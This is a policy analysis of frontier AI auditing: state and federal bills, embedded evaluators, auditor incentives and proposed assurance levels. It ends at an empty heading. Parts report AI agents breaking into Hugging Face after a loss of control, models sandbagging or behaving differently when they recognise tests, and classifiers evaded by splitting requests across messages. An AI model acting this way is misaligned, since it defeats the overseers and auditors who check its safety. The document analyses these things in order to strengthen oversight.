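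Registration could be expensive for auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through fees. If 50 auditors registered and fees covered the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year. A big accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small non-profit might not.

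Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of the bill "premature" at a hearing, because the field lacked objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. Lawmakers largely conceded this point in the final law, which requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". A register can still be useful before standards exist, because clients and journalists can use it to look up who does this work and how, though not who does it well.

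### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. They circulated it for comment and did not formally introduce it. The draft ran to 269 pages and had four other backers from both parties (Roll Call, 2026). Only part of it concerned frontier developers, and the rest covered subjects such as education, the labour market and research.

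According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain an IVO to check whether it had followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would happen twice a year.

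In exchange, the draft would have put a three-year block on state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, with the same six backers. It is narrower than the June draft. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes it as part of that draft's broader framework, and the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* says it supplies the text for one part of the draft. But the sponsors changed the audit rules and the block on state laws considerably, so the June summary is not a reliable guide to the July bill.

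The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) replaces the single IVO audit with two kinds of check, and "very large" developers would have to undergo both.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which frontier developers | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Very large: over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
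| Who carries it out | A competent third party, with no licence needed | An IVO with a federal licence |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Do the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| When the duty begins | One year after the bill becomes law | One year after the government licenses the first IVO able to take on a client |

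For developers that qualify later, each duty begins 90 days after they do, if that date falls after the one in the table.

The July bill's thresholds cover different companies from the June draft's. A developer with $600 million in revenue that had spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years would have needed an IVO under the draft but would need no audit under the bill. A young laboratory with very little revenue that had spent $2 billion of investors' money on training would probably have been exempt under the draft, but the bill would require a yearly audit once its revenue over three years passed $50 million.

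The block on state laws is narrower than before, but it no longer expires. States could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. This would very likely stop Illinois from enforcing its audit requirement and would probably stop California from assigning evaluators to work inside developers. SB 813 and AB 1405 would be more likely to survive, because SB 813 is voluntary for developers and AB 1405 imposes its duties on auditors.

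Neither federal text had become law by mid-September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

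### What a federal licence would involve

The yearly compliance audit closely follows the Illinois clause, down to the list of what a report must contain. But the auditor would have access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as materials, which would make it harder for a developer to refuse interviews or access to the model. The IVO assessment differs much more from the Illinois clause.

An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. An applicant would have to submit a plan covering its methods, staff's technical qualifications, subcontractors, procedure for prescribing fixes and way of keeping up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Later regulations would set detailed conflict-of-interest rules, which would have to require IVOs to report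 their funding sources and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if, among other things, the plan proved materially misleading, the IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to carry out.

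IVOs would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a draft before officials saw it. If new information undermined an earlier finding of adequate protection, the IVO would have seven days to issue a supplementary report. This would partly meet Brundage and colleagues' call for audit findings to have expiry dates.

Under the bill, a developer that refused access or failed to respond to a report could be fined up to $1 million a day. The developer would not have to follow the report's recommendations, but it would have to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The IVO would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model.

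The bill gives legal protection to IVOs, but not to developers in return for a good assessment. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity would probably attract more applicants, since few small organisations could insure themselves against a catastrophe. It would also remove a reason to be careful, so the threat of losing the licence would have to deter most of the carelessness that lawsuits deter in other professions.

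The hardest part is the bill's standard, which defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose one IVO estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model will help cause an attack that kills a million people, which is 100 expected deaths, and another estimates a 1 in a million chance, which is one. Each must then weigh its figure against the model's benefits, including lives it might save through medical research. Nobody has a record of such attacks that could show either estimate is wrong, so an IVO that wanted to please a client could choose the lower one.

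### Regulatory markets

The arrangement resembles an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2019 and developed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies that regulate themselves are accountable to nobody. Under their proposal, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Each company must buy regulation from one of them but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government suspends those whose clients do not achieve the outcome.

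SB 813 keeps the licensing but leaves out most of the rest, including the required outcome and the duty to buy audits. The FRONTIER Act has both, at least for the largest developers. Fathom praises the bill because it does not "freeze a single testing method into statute" and lets competing verifiers improve their methods. That is an advantage because, as CDT notes, there is little agreement about the key risks and how they might arise.

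The theory works best when the government can measure the outcome. If private regulators oversaw self-driving cars, officials could count crashes per million miles and suspend any regulator whose clients crashed too often. AI catastrophes are expected to be so rare that officials would have nothing to count before the first one. They would have to rely on indirect measures such as security breaches, near misses and second opinions, and a verifier could score well on these for years while missing a catastrophic risk.

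### Competition to be lenient

The main objection to the theory is that companies will choose the most lenient verifier. Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger, so they want the government to supervise the private regulators closely. The pressure on verifiers to be lenient would be unusually strong in frontier AI because there are so few customers. An IVO with two clients could lose half its income if one left for a more lenient rival.

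The best evidence that such pressure changes auditors' reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because these changes were tested together, the effect of the repeat measurements alone is unknown.

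California's laws and the FRONTIER Act all let the developer choose and pay the verifier. But the FRONTIER Act gives an IVO one strong reason to be strict, because an IVO that gave a written warning may keep its licence if a client's model later proves unsafe. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to reproduce or validate the findings of an earlier one, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. However, the bill doesn't specify how often this should happen, or require a different IVO to do the second assessment.

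### What inspections of company auditors have found

The usual proposal is therefore a permanent body that inspects the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend such an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing the company and another $27 million from consulting for it. Before the PCAOB, accounting firms had largely policed themselves by reviewing one another.

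The PCAOB registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards for their work and can fine them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. Fees on listed companies and brokers pay for most of this, so an audit firm can't reduce the board's funding by taking its business elsewhere.

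The board's inspectors found that auditors had signed their opinion without enough evidence in 40% of the audits inspected in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four biggest firms, the share was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. These figures overstate the problem in the profession as a whole, because inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Even so, the rates are high for a profession with detailed standards and two decades of inspections. AI verifiers have neither, so there is little reason to expect their early work to be better.

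Inspections may improve audits even when many audits fail them. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) tested this by comparing auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors in countries whose governments refused to allow its inspections. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. The prospect of inspection seems to have made them more willing to report bad news, which critics fear competing verifiers will avoid doing.

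Inspection may drive some auditors out of the market. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies in the years around the reform. Those firms tended to do poorer work than the ones that stayed, so investors may have lost little. Similar departures would matter more in frontier AI, which has far fewer auditors.

An inspector can also become too close to the firms it inspects. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The information came from people who had moved from the board to KPMG and from a board employee who hoped to do the same.

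A PCAOB for AI could do part of its work now, without agreement about how safe a model should be. Its inspectors could check whether a verifier had run the tests it described, seen the logs it relied on and kept proper records. AB 1405 and the FRONTIER Act both require verifiers to keep supporting documents, which inspectors could review. But AB 1405 relies on complaints to start an investigation, and neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER Act sets a schedule of inspections, although the regulations under each could add one.

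Inspectors would find it much harder to tell a lenient judgement from a reasonable one than they do in company audits. When a company auditor accepts an inflated profit, an inspector can point to the accounting rule that forbids it. No such rule would help with the two estimates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. An inspector would need enough expertise to challenge the reasoning behind them, and developers and verifiers want to hire the same experts. The June draft would have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale. It would also have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, compared with the PCAOB's 2025 budget of about $400 million. The FRONTIER Act contains neither provision.

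## California's ASSURE Act: evaluators placed inside the companies

California's new laws on auditors and the FRONTIER Act all let a developer choose who checks it. On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote the law creating the state's register of AI auditors, introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. It would remove that choice by having California assign evaluators to work inside the largest frontier developers. AB 1 is still only a bill, and the legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

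### What AB 1 would require

AB 1 would rewrite SB 53, the 2025 law that made developers publish safety frameworks. According to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, some duties would apply to every frontier developer, and the heaviest only to those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A young laboratory with a big research budget and few sales could therefore meet AB 1's threshold but not the one in Illinois, which is based on revenue.

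The bill also covers smaller models. *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill (Mowshowitz, 2026), puts the new threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. The 10,000-chip cluster that would need nearly four months to reach the Illinois threshold would reach this one in about twelve days.

The bill would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that developers would also have to address severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the bill would cut the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Assessments would then have to cover many more kinds of accident,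 which could draw attention away from the rare disasters SB 53 addressed. But smaller accidents will probably happen more often, so evaluators might eventually be able to check a developer's predictions against what happened.

Developers would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Illinois allows 72 hours. The California Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about it. According to Newsweek, an order could suspend a model's training, use or release.

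Mowshowitz lists the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a formal co-sponsor of AB 1 and the speaker of the Assembly as a co-author. Individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also welcomed the bill in a personal capacity. Governor Newsom's administration recently recommended baseline safety standards and a "kill switch" for models, both of which were in the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. But Newsom is about to leave office, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign AB 1.

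Congress could also block the plan by passing the FRONTIER Act. Newsweek notes that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with California's proposals.

### Incidents that companies may not have had to report

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI lost control of some of its AI agents, which broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether this incident, or any other in the past year, was serious enough for SB 53 to require a report to the state. Lost Coast Outpost reports that companies have disclosed dozens of cases of losing control of AI systems, and that much of what the public knows about these cases comes from voluntary disclosure. Bauer-Kahan's office argues that public accountability cannot depend on a company's willingness to share information.

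The companies did share this information, to their credit, and a defender of the present law could point to that. But outsiders cannot count the incidents that a company kept to itself, and a company that reports voluntarily also decides how much to tell and when.

The uncertainty over SB 53 is a strong argument for a clearer reporting rule, and AB 1 would name loss-of-control incidents explicitly. The uncertainty is a weaker argument for embedded evaluators, since a clear rule might be enough for a company that notices its incidents and reports them honestly. Evaluators are useful when a company misses an incident or decides it was minor. Someone who can read the company's monitoring logs might find such an incident within days, while a yearly auditor might find it months later, if at all.

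### What an evaluator can see from inside

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that such tests miss risks that depend on how a developer uses and governs its models internally. An embedded evaluator would have employee-like access to the company's systems, staff and documents. GovAI wants evaluators to start by assessing at least three things: how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they pursue the aims their developers intended.

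Suppose a developer says that it monitors every internal agent with access to the internet. An evaluator outside the company can read a description of the monitoring system and ask questions about it. An embedded evaluator could pick 500 of these agents' runs from last month at random from the company's records and look for each one in the monitoring logs. If 15 were missing, the developer's statement would be false, and the evaluator could estimate that roughly 3% of runs were not monitored. The evaluator could then ask what the agents had been doing in those 15 runs and why nobody had noticed.

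Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluations center on trying to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. This approach makes evaluations easier to compare, but it lets a developer avoid scrutiny of a subject by making no claim about it. Developers would have less control over the agenda if evaluators had the right to choose additional questions.

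Some companies already let evaluators in without a law requiring it. In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier developers called for embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give them the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research and METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but finds that they get less access than Altman pledged. A law that only stopped OpenAI from choosing its own evaluators would not have given them more access.

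### Who should choose the evaluator

Bauer-Kahan's office says in its summary of AB 1 that the state would assign the evaluators, but does not explain how the state would select them, who would pay them, how long they would stay or who would receive their reports. Who chooses the evaluator and who pays are separate questions, although debates about audits often treat them as one.

Letting the company choose its evaluator has practical advantages. The company knows which specialists it needs, can sign a contract quickly, and will show more to people it trusts. OpenAI's four agreements show that a developer can choose well when the public is watching. But an evaluator that hopes to work for the company again has a reason to be lenient, and the usual conflict-of-interest rules do little to remove it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter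 with more than 100 signatories, asks frontier companies not to own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings. An evaluator on a flat fee, with no other business at the company, would meet all these conditions and could still lose its contract after a harsh report.

The Gujarat experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues is the strongest evidence for not letting companies choose their own auditors. Pollution auditors there filed far fewer false reports once the researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Assignment by the state would copy only part of that system and could achieve much less without the rest. Evaluators whom the company can't dismiss have no reason to flatter it, but they also have little reason to work hard if nobody checks their work.

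Repeat checks would also settle fewer questions in AI than they did in Gujarat. A second evaluator could recount the unmonitored agents, but might honestly disagree with the first about whether a model was scheming. For such judgements, the nearest substitute may be the AI Evaluator Forum's suggestion that several organisations work inside each company and report publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's own staff.

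The state would have its own interests in the choice of evaluators. A governor who wanted AI companies to stay in California might prefer lenient evaluators, and one who was campaigning against those companies might prefer harsh ones. Random selection from a list of qualified organisations would deal with both problems, but only if the list were long enough. If twelve organisations were qualified and four of them already worked for the developer, a strict rule against existing business ties would leave eight. If only three of those understood biological weapons and two of the three were busy, only one would be available, and the selection could not be random.

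### Who should pay

An evaluator's source of funding matters mainly because the funder may be able to stop paying. A developer could pay for an entire examination without gaining much influence, as long as it could not set, delay or withdraw the fee. The fees that fund the PCAOB work roughly this way.

A pooled fund for AI evaluators could collect a levy from every large developer and pay evaluators at fixed rates. If the levy were 0.1% of frontier research spending, for example, a developer at AB 1's $100 million threshold would pay $100,000 a year, and one that spent $10 billion would pay $10 million. Because $100,000 might not pay for even one experienced evaluator, the biggest companies would have to subsidise inspections of the others. The public needs those inspections too, but the biggest companies would probably object to funding their competitors'.

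State funding would avoid that argument, though legislators could cut it in a bad year or under pressure from the industry. Charitable funding has weaknesses too. Bak-Coleman objects that the AI Evaluator Forum's existing conditions for independent evaluation allow an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator that refuses all payment from developers might therefore still depend on a donor who gains when a developer's shares rise.

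The amount of funding matters as much as its source. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or lack access or influence over decisions. Fixed rates would have to be high enough to attract people whom developers also want to hire, which would be difficult. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, a developer offers an evaluator a job at four times the salary, plus shares, during the evaluation. A pooled fund would remove the evaluator's worry about the next contract, but it could not compete with such an offer.

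Of these arrangements, a levy that developers cannot withhold, combined with random assignment by the state and repeat checks, comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. It would also take the longest to set up. Until there are enough evaluators, the state might choose from several candidates the developer proposes, which would limit the developer's influence while still using its knowledge of the work.

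### Evaluators who grow too close

An evaluator who spends months in a company's office, unlike one who visits briefly, gets to know the people there, relies on them to explain how things work and may come to see problems as they do. The evaluator will naturally want to help fix weak safeguards, and may later have to judge a safeguard they helped to design. The prospect of a job at the company makes it even harder to stay independent. The leak of the PCAOB's inspection plans to KPMG shows that even a body created to be independent can be vulnerable.

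Limiting how long each evaluator stays, and imposing a waiting period before they may work for the company, is a better remedy than keeping evaluators at a distance, which would again leave them dependent on whatever the company chose to send. Evaluators in the building can also hear from worried employees, to whom AB 1 would give stronger legal protection. A new evaluator may need months to understand a developer's internal systems, but overlapping terms would let one evaluator teach the next. Having several organisations present would also help, because if one team grew too friendly with the company, another might contradict its findings.

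### Secrets and urgent warnings

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. An embedded evaluator could see training methods that a rival would like to copy and security weaknesses that an attacker could use. An organisation assigned to several developers would learn all their secrets, and each evaluator would add an account that a spy could try to steal. Bak-Coleman points out that the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions require an evaluator to disclose if it is owned by a competitor of the company it is examining, but do not expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. A state that forced companies to admit evaluators would need a stricter rule.

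GovAI replies that embedding can provide deep access under stronger security controls. For example, if evaluators work on the developer's own machines, sensitive files don't have to leave the company. This would probably reduce the risk of leaks, but it could also give the evaluator less privacy. A company that records which files an evaluator opens can guess what the evaluator suspects and prepare an explanation, or do something worse. Evaluators would need a place to keep notes that the company could not read. They would also need a rule that lets the company check its access records for signs of theft but not use them to follow an investigation.

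Secrecy also limits what evaluators can tell everyone else. GovAI recommends that they publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to raise urgent concerns, since a problem such as a failure in a company's monitoring can't wait three months to be reported. The company's managers should normally hear first because they can fix the problem fastest, but an upcoming product release may give them a reason to delay. AB 1's emergency powers would let the state act on such a warning if it received one. Suspending training by mistake could be very expensive, so the Office of Emergency Services would need enough expertise of its own to judge whether the evaluator was right.

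## The four assurance levels: a proposed method for auditing a developer

The laws and bills in Illinois, California and Congress deal mainly with who should examine an AI developer and leave most of the method to the examiner. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a method and grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor checks directly and how much it accepts from the company without checking.

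A high level does not mean the company is safe, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those whose systems have come within three months of the state of the art in the past year.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | Feasible from (January 2026 forecast) |
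|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | One system, in several versions, plus a few internal documents and interviews, over weeks or a few months | Most of what the company says about itself | Already feasible |
| 2, moderate | Key systems with their safeguards removed, samples of logs, detailed safety documents and staff from several departments, over months | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026 |
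| 3, high | The internals of every model, any relevant record or person, and continuous monitoring, over years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | All of that plus the hardware, with surprise inspections by several independent teams, continuously | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

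Brundage and colleagues assumed that large investments would begin soon when they gave dates for levels 3 and 4. Their cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

### One safety claim at each level

Suppose a developer sells a chat assistant and publishes the claim "our safeguards block weapons assistance". The developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added separate programs, called classifiers, that scan questions and answers and block any that look dangerous.

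At level 1, the auditor questions the model and can turn its classifiers off to learn what it would reveal if they failed, or leave them on to learn which attacks get through. The auditor also reads the model's written reasoning and interviews a few key staff. After three weeks, it might report that it found no reliable way to get help with a weapon. This makes an obvious failure unlikely, but a more skilled attacker might have succeeded, and the auditor has to trust the company that customers get the version it tested. Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the peak of current practice and count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They admit that some other professions would not call such a limited examination an audit.

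A level 2 auditor spends months on the same claim. It reads the company's full safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. It repeats some of the company's tests and reads samples of the logs, which makes it harder for the company to report only its best results. It also compares statistical patterns in the public assistant's answers with those of the model it tested, to check that they are the same model. The auditor can then say that the safeguards on the public assistant work as described and that staff followed the release procedure.

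But a level 2 auditor examines only a sample of what the company runs. If the developer has 40 versions of its model, including special ones for business customers, and one of them has its weapons classifier switched off, an auditor who picks ten at random has a 75% chance of missing it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system.

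A level 3 auditor would have access to all 40 versions and to any models the company uses only internally. It would stay for years, follow major decisions as managers make them and receive an alert when somebody changes a safeguard. It could conclude that the claim is true across the whole company, and withdraw that conclusion if the claim stopped being true. Someone determined to cheat could still tamper with the monitoring equipment. Brundage and colleagues accept that, when the stakes are very high, someone who expects the company to take every opportunity to deceive would not rely on level 3.

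Such a sceptic might be a rival government. Level 4 borrows from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues suggest it could be used, for example, to check that the United States and China were keeping to an agreement on basic AI safety standards. Several separate teams would inspect data centres at short notice and take some chips apart to look for tampering. They could confirm that the company was not secretly running a copy of the model without its safeguards.

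Even a level 4 auditor could not conclude that the safeguards will block every attempt. The higher levels make it harder for a company to mislead an auditor about which safeguards it has and where it uses them. They help much less in predicting whether those safeguards would stop an attack nobody has thought of yet, which even a completely honest company doesn't know.

Current American law requires little by the standard of these levels. An Illinois auditor who read documents but never tested a model would not reach level 1. No audit that the developer pays for, in Illinois or under the FRONTIER Act, could reach level 3, which also requires someone else to pay.

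One weakness of the scheme is that each level combines access, duration and independence, which may not go together in practice. An evaluator embedded in a company for six weeks with unrestricted access would have roughly the access of level 3 and the duration of level 1. A report on that work would be clearer if it described access, duration and independence separately.

### What is missing for levels 3 and 4

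In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. An auditor can check the records it receives, but the hardest problem at these levels is finding out whether the company has left anything out. Brundage and colleagues give the example of somebody carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, which could have very large consequences but might not appear in any record.

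A partial solution is compute accounting, which tracks what a company's chips were used for. A developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose its logs account for 70 million of them. If each chip performs a million billion operations a second, the missing two million hours amount to about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the Illinois threshold for a frontier model. The auditor can therefore rule out a secret training run large enough to reach that threshold during the month. The auditor can't rule out that somebody used the missing hours to strip the safeguards from an existing model, because that takes far less computing. The calculation also fails if the logs are false or the company has chips it did not declare.

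Brundage and colleagues therefore want research on "proof of training", which would give auditors technical evidence of how a company used large amounts of computing power. They also suggest a simpler method, paying rewards to employees who reveal hidden models or unexplained computing.

The developer's need for secrecy makes completeness harder to achieve. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that its public model was the one the auditor had tested, without handing over the weights. These proofs still take too much computing to be practical for large models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried running evaluations in a protected area of a chip, so that neither side sees the other's secrets, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

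The auditor also has to know when something changes. A data diode, a device that lets information flow in only one direction, could send an agreed signal out of a data centre without giving anyone outside a way in. The signal could confirm, for example, that the machines were still running the audited model. Until such equipment is ready, a developer could admit embedded auditors, as the largest American banks and nuclear power plants already do. They may make parts of level 3 achievable fairly soon, but they would help much less with level 4 because they can't watch every server.

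### The steps of an adversarial audit

An adversarial audit of the weapons claim would begin by making the claim precise enough to test. The auditor and the company would agree on which products and weapons it covers, how skilled the attacker is and how much help counts as assistance. A testable version might be "A biology graduate with 100 hours cannot get useful help with a biological weapon from our public assistant beyond what a search engine provides." Before seeing any results, the auditor would also write down its planned tests and which results would count as failure, so that neither side could change the criteria later.

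ISAE 3000, the international counterpart of American accountants' attestation standards, separates five roles. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* lists them as the party responsible for the subject, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the work, the practitioner who gives the independent conclusion, and the people who rely on that conclusion. A developer that tests its own model and hires its own auditor fills the first three of these roles.

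The next step is an access contract, which should state what the auditor may open, copy and publish, and who will settle disputes. The auditor needs a place to run its tests where the company can't watch, and a promise that the company will not keep the questions or train on them. It also needs a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, to see the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed. If the company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to treat the refusal as a sign that the evidence was unfavourable (an "adverse inference"). This is harsher than declining to give an opinion, so it gives the company more reason to cooperate.

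The auditor then designs tests that the company has not seen. The auditor can hide distinctive strings of text among the questions. If a later model reproduces them, the auditor will know that the company trained on the test. The questions also have to measure the relevant ability. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure only knowledge of general microbiology, which falls far short of the ability to build a weapon.

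When the auditor attacks the safeguards, it should work like the penetration testers whom companies hire to break into their own networks. Good penetration testers look for small weaknesses and combine them, rather than only following a checklist. For instance, a classifier that checks each message separately may miss a request that is dangerous only in combination with earlier ones. If an attack works, the company can fix the weakness and the auditor can try again. The report should describe both attempts.

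A successful defence in June doesn't show that the safeguards were on in March, so the auditor also checks records. The auditor could pick 20 dates at random from the past year and ask for the classifier's settings on each. It could then interview engineers separately about what happens when a strict classifier annoys paying customers, and compare their answers with the written policy. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype set of tools that Carnegie Mellon researchers built for this part of the work, including interview questions for each person responsible for a system and a rubric that rates both the process and its results.

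Before the auditor publishes anything, the company gets a chance to correct factual errors. Pointing out that the auditor tested an outdated classifier would be a proper correction, but asking the auditor to replace "weak" with "developing" would not. The auditor should record the company's objections and its own responses, and an arbitrator can deal with any remaining dispute.

In the final report, the auditor states what it examined, what it left out and why, the assurance level, its conclusions and reasoning, and any recommendations. The report should contain enough detail for a second auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps. Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. The company could give the public a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.

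The report also has to state when its findings expire. The finding on weapons might lapse if the company released a new version of the model, loosened the classifier or gave the assistant a new tool, such as web search. Management practices change more slowly, so reviewing them once or twice a year may be enough. It is hard to decide how large a change has to be before it matters. Financial auditors have rough thresholds for this, but AI auditors have not agreed on any.

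### Why passing the tests is weak evidence

Suppose the auditor tries 1,000 times to get past the safeguards and fails every time. If those attempts were a random sample of real attacks, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of attacks would succeed, because at that rate the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A 0.3% success rate would still mean about 3,000 successes in a million attempts.

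Real attacks are not a random sample either, because attackers learn from their failures and share the methods that work. One discovery can quickly raise the success rate far above what any test suggested. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating "absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws in safety arguments. It also reports that small changes in a question's wording can have surprising effects on a model's results, so another auditor might get different results from what looks like the same test.

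A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as an unusually neat problem or an invented company. A model that notices them might deliberately perform badly (researchers call this sandbagging) or just be more careful than usual. In both cases the auditor doesn't learn how the model behaves outside tests, which is what the public needs to know. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could carry out very sophisticated schemes to undermine an audit, but a model can behave more carefully during a test without any such scheme.

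Deeper access helps an auditor check whether a model behaved differently because it suspected a test. The auditor may find this suspicion in the model's written reasoning, though the model may not write it down. With access to the weights, the auditor can also suppress the internal activity that accompanies such suspicion and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the original result was misleading. Otherwise, the auditor has somewhat better evidence, but may have suppressed the wrong activity.

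With deeper access, an audit can also support the argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. If experts retrained the helpful-only model and still could not get serious help with a weapon from it, the developer could make that argument, and safety would depend much less on the safeguards. This result would be far stronger evidence than a list of failed attacks, but Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests showed that such evidence is becoming harder to obtain as models improve.

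### The danger of realistic tests

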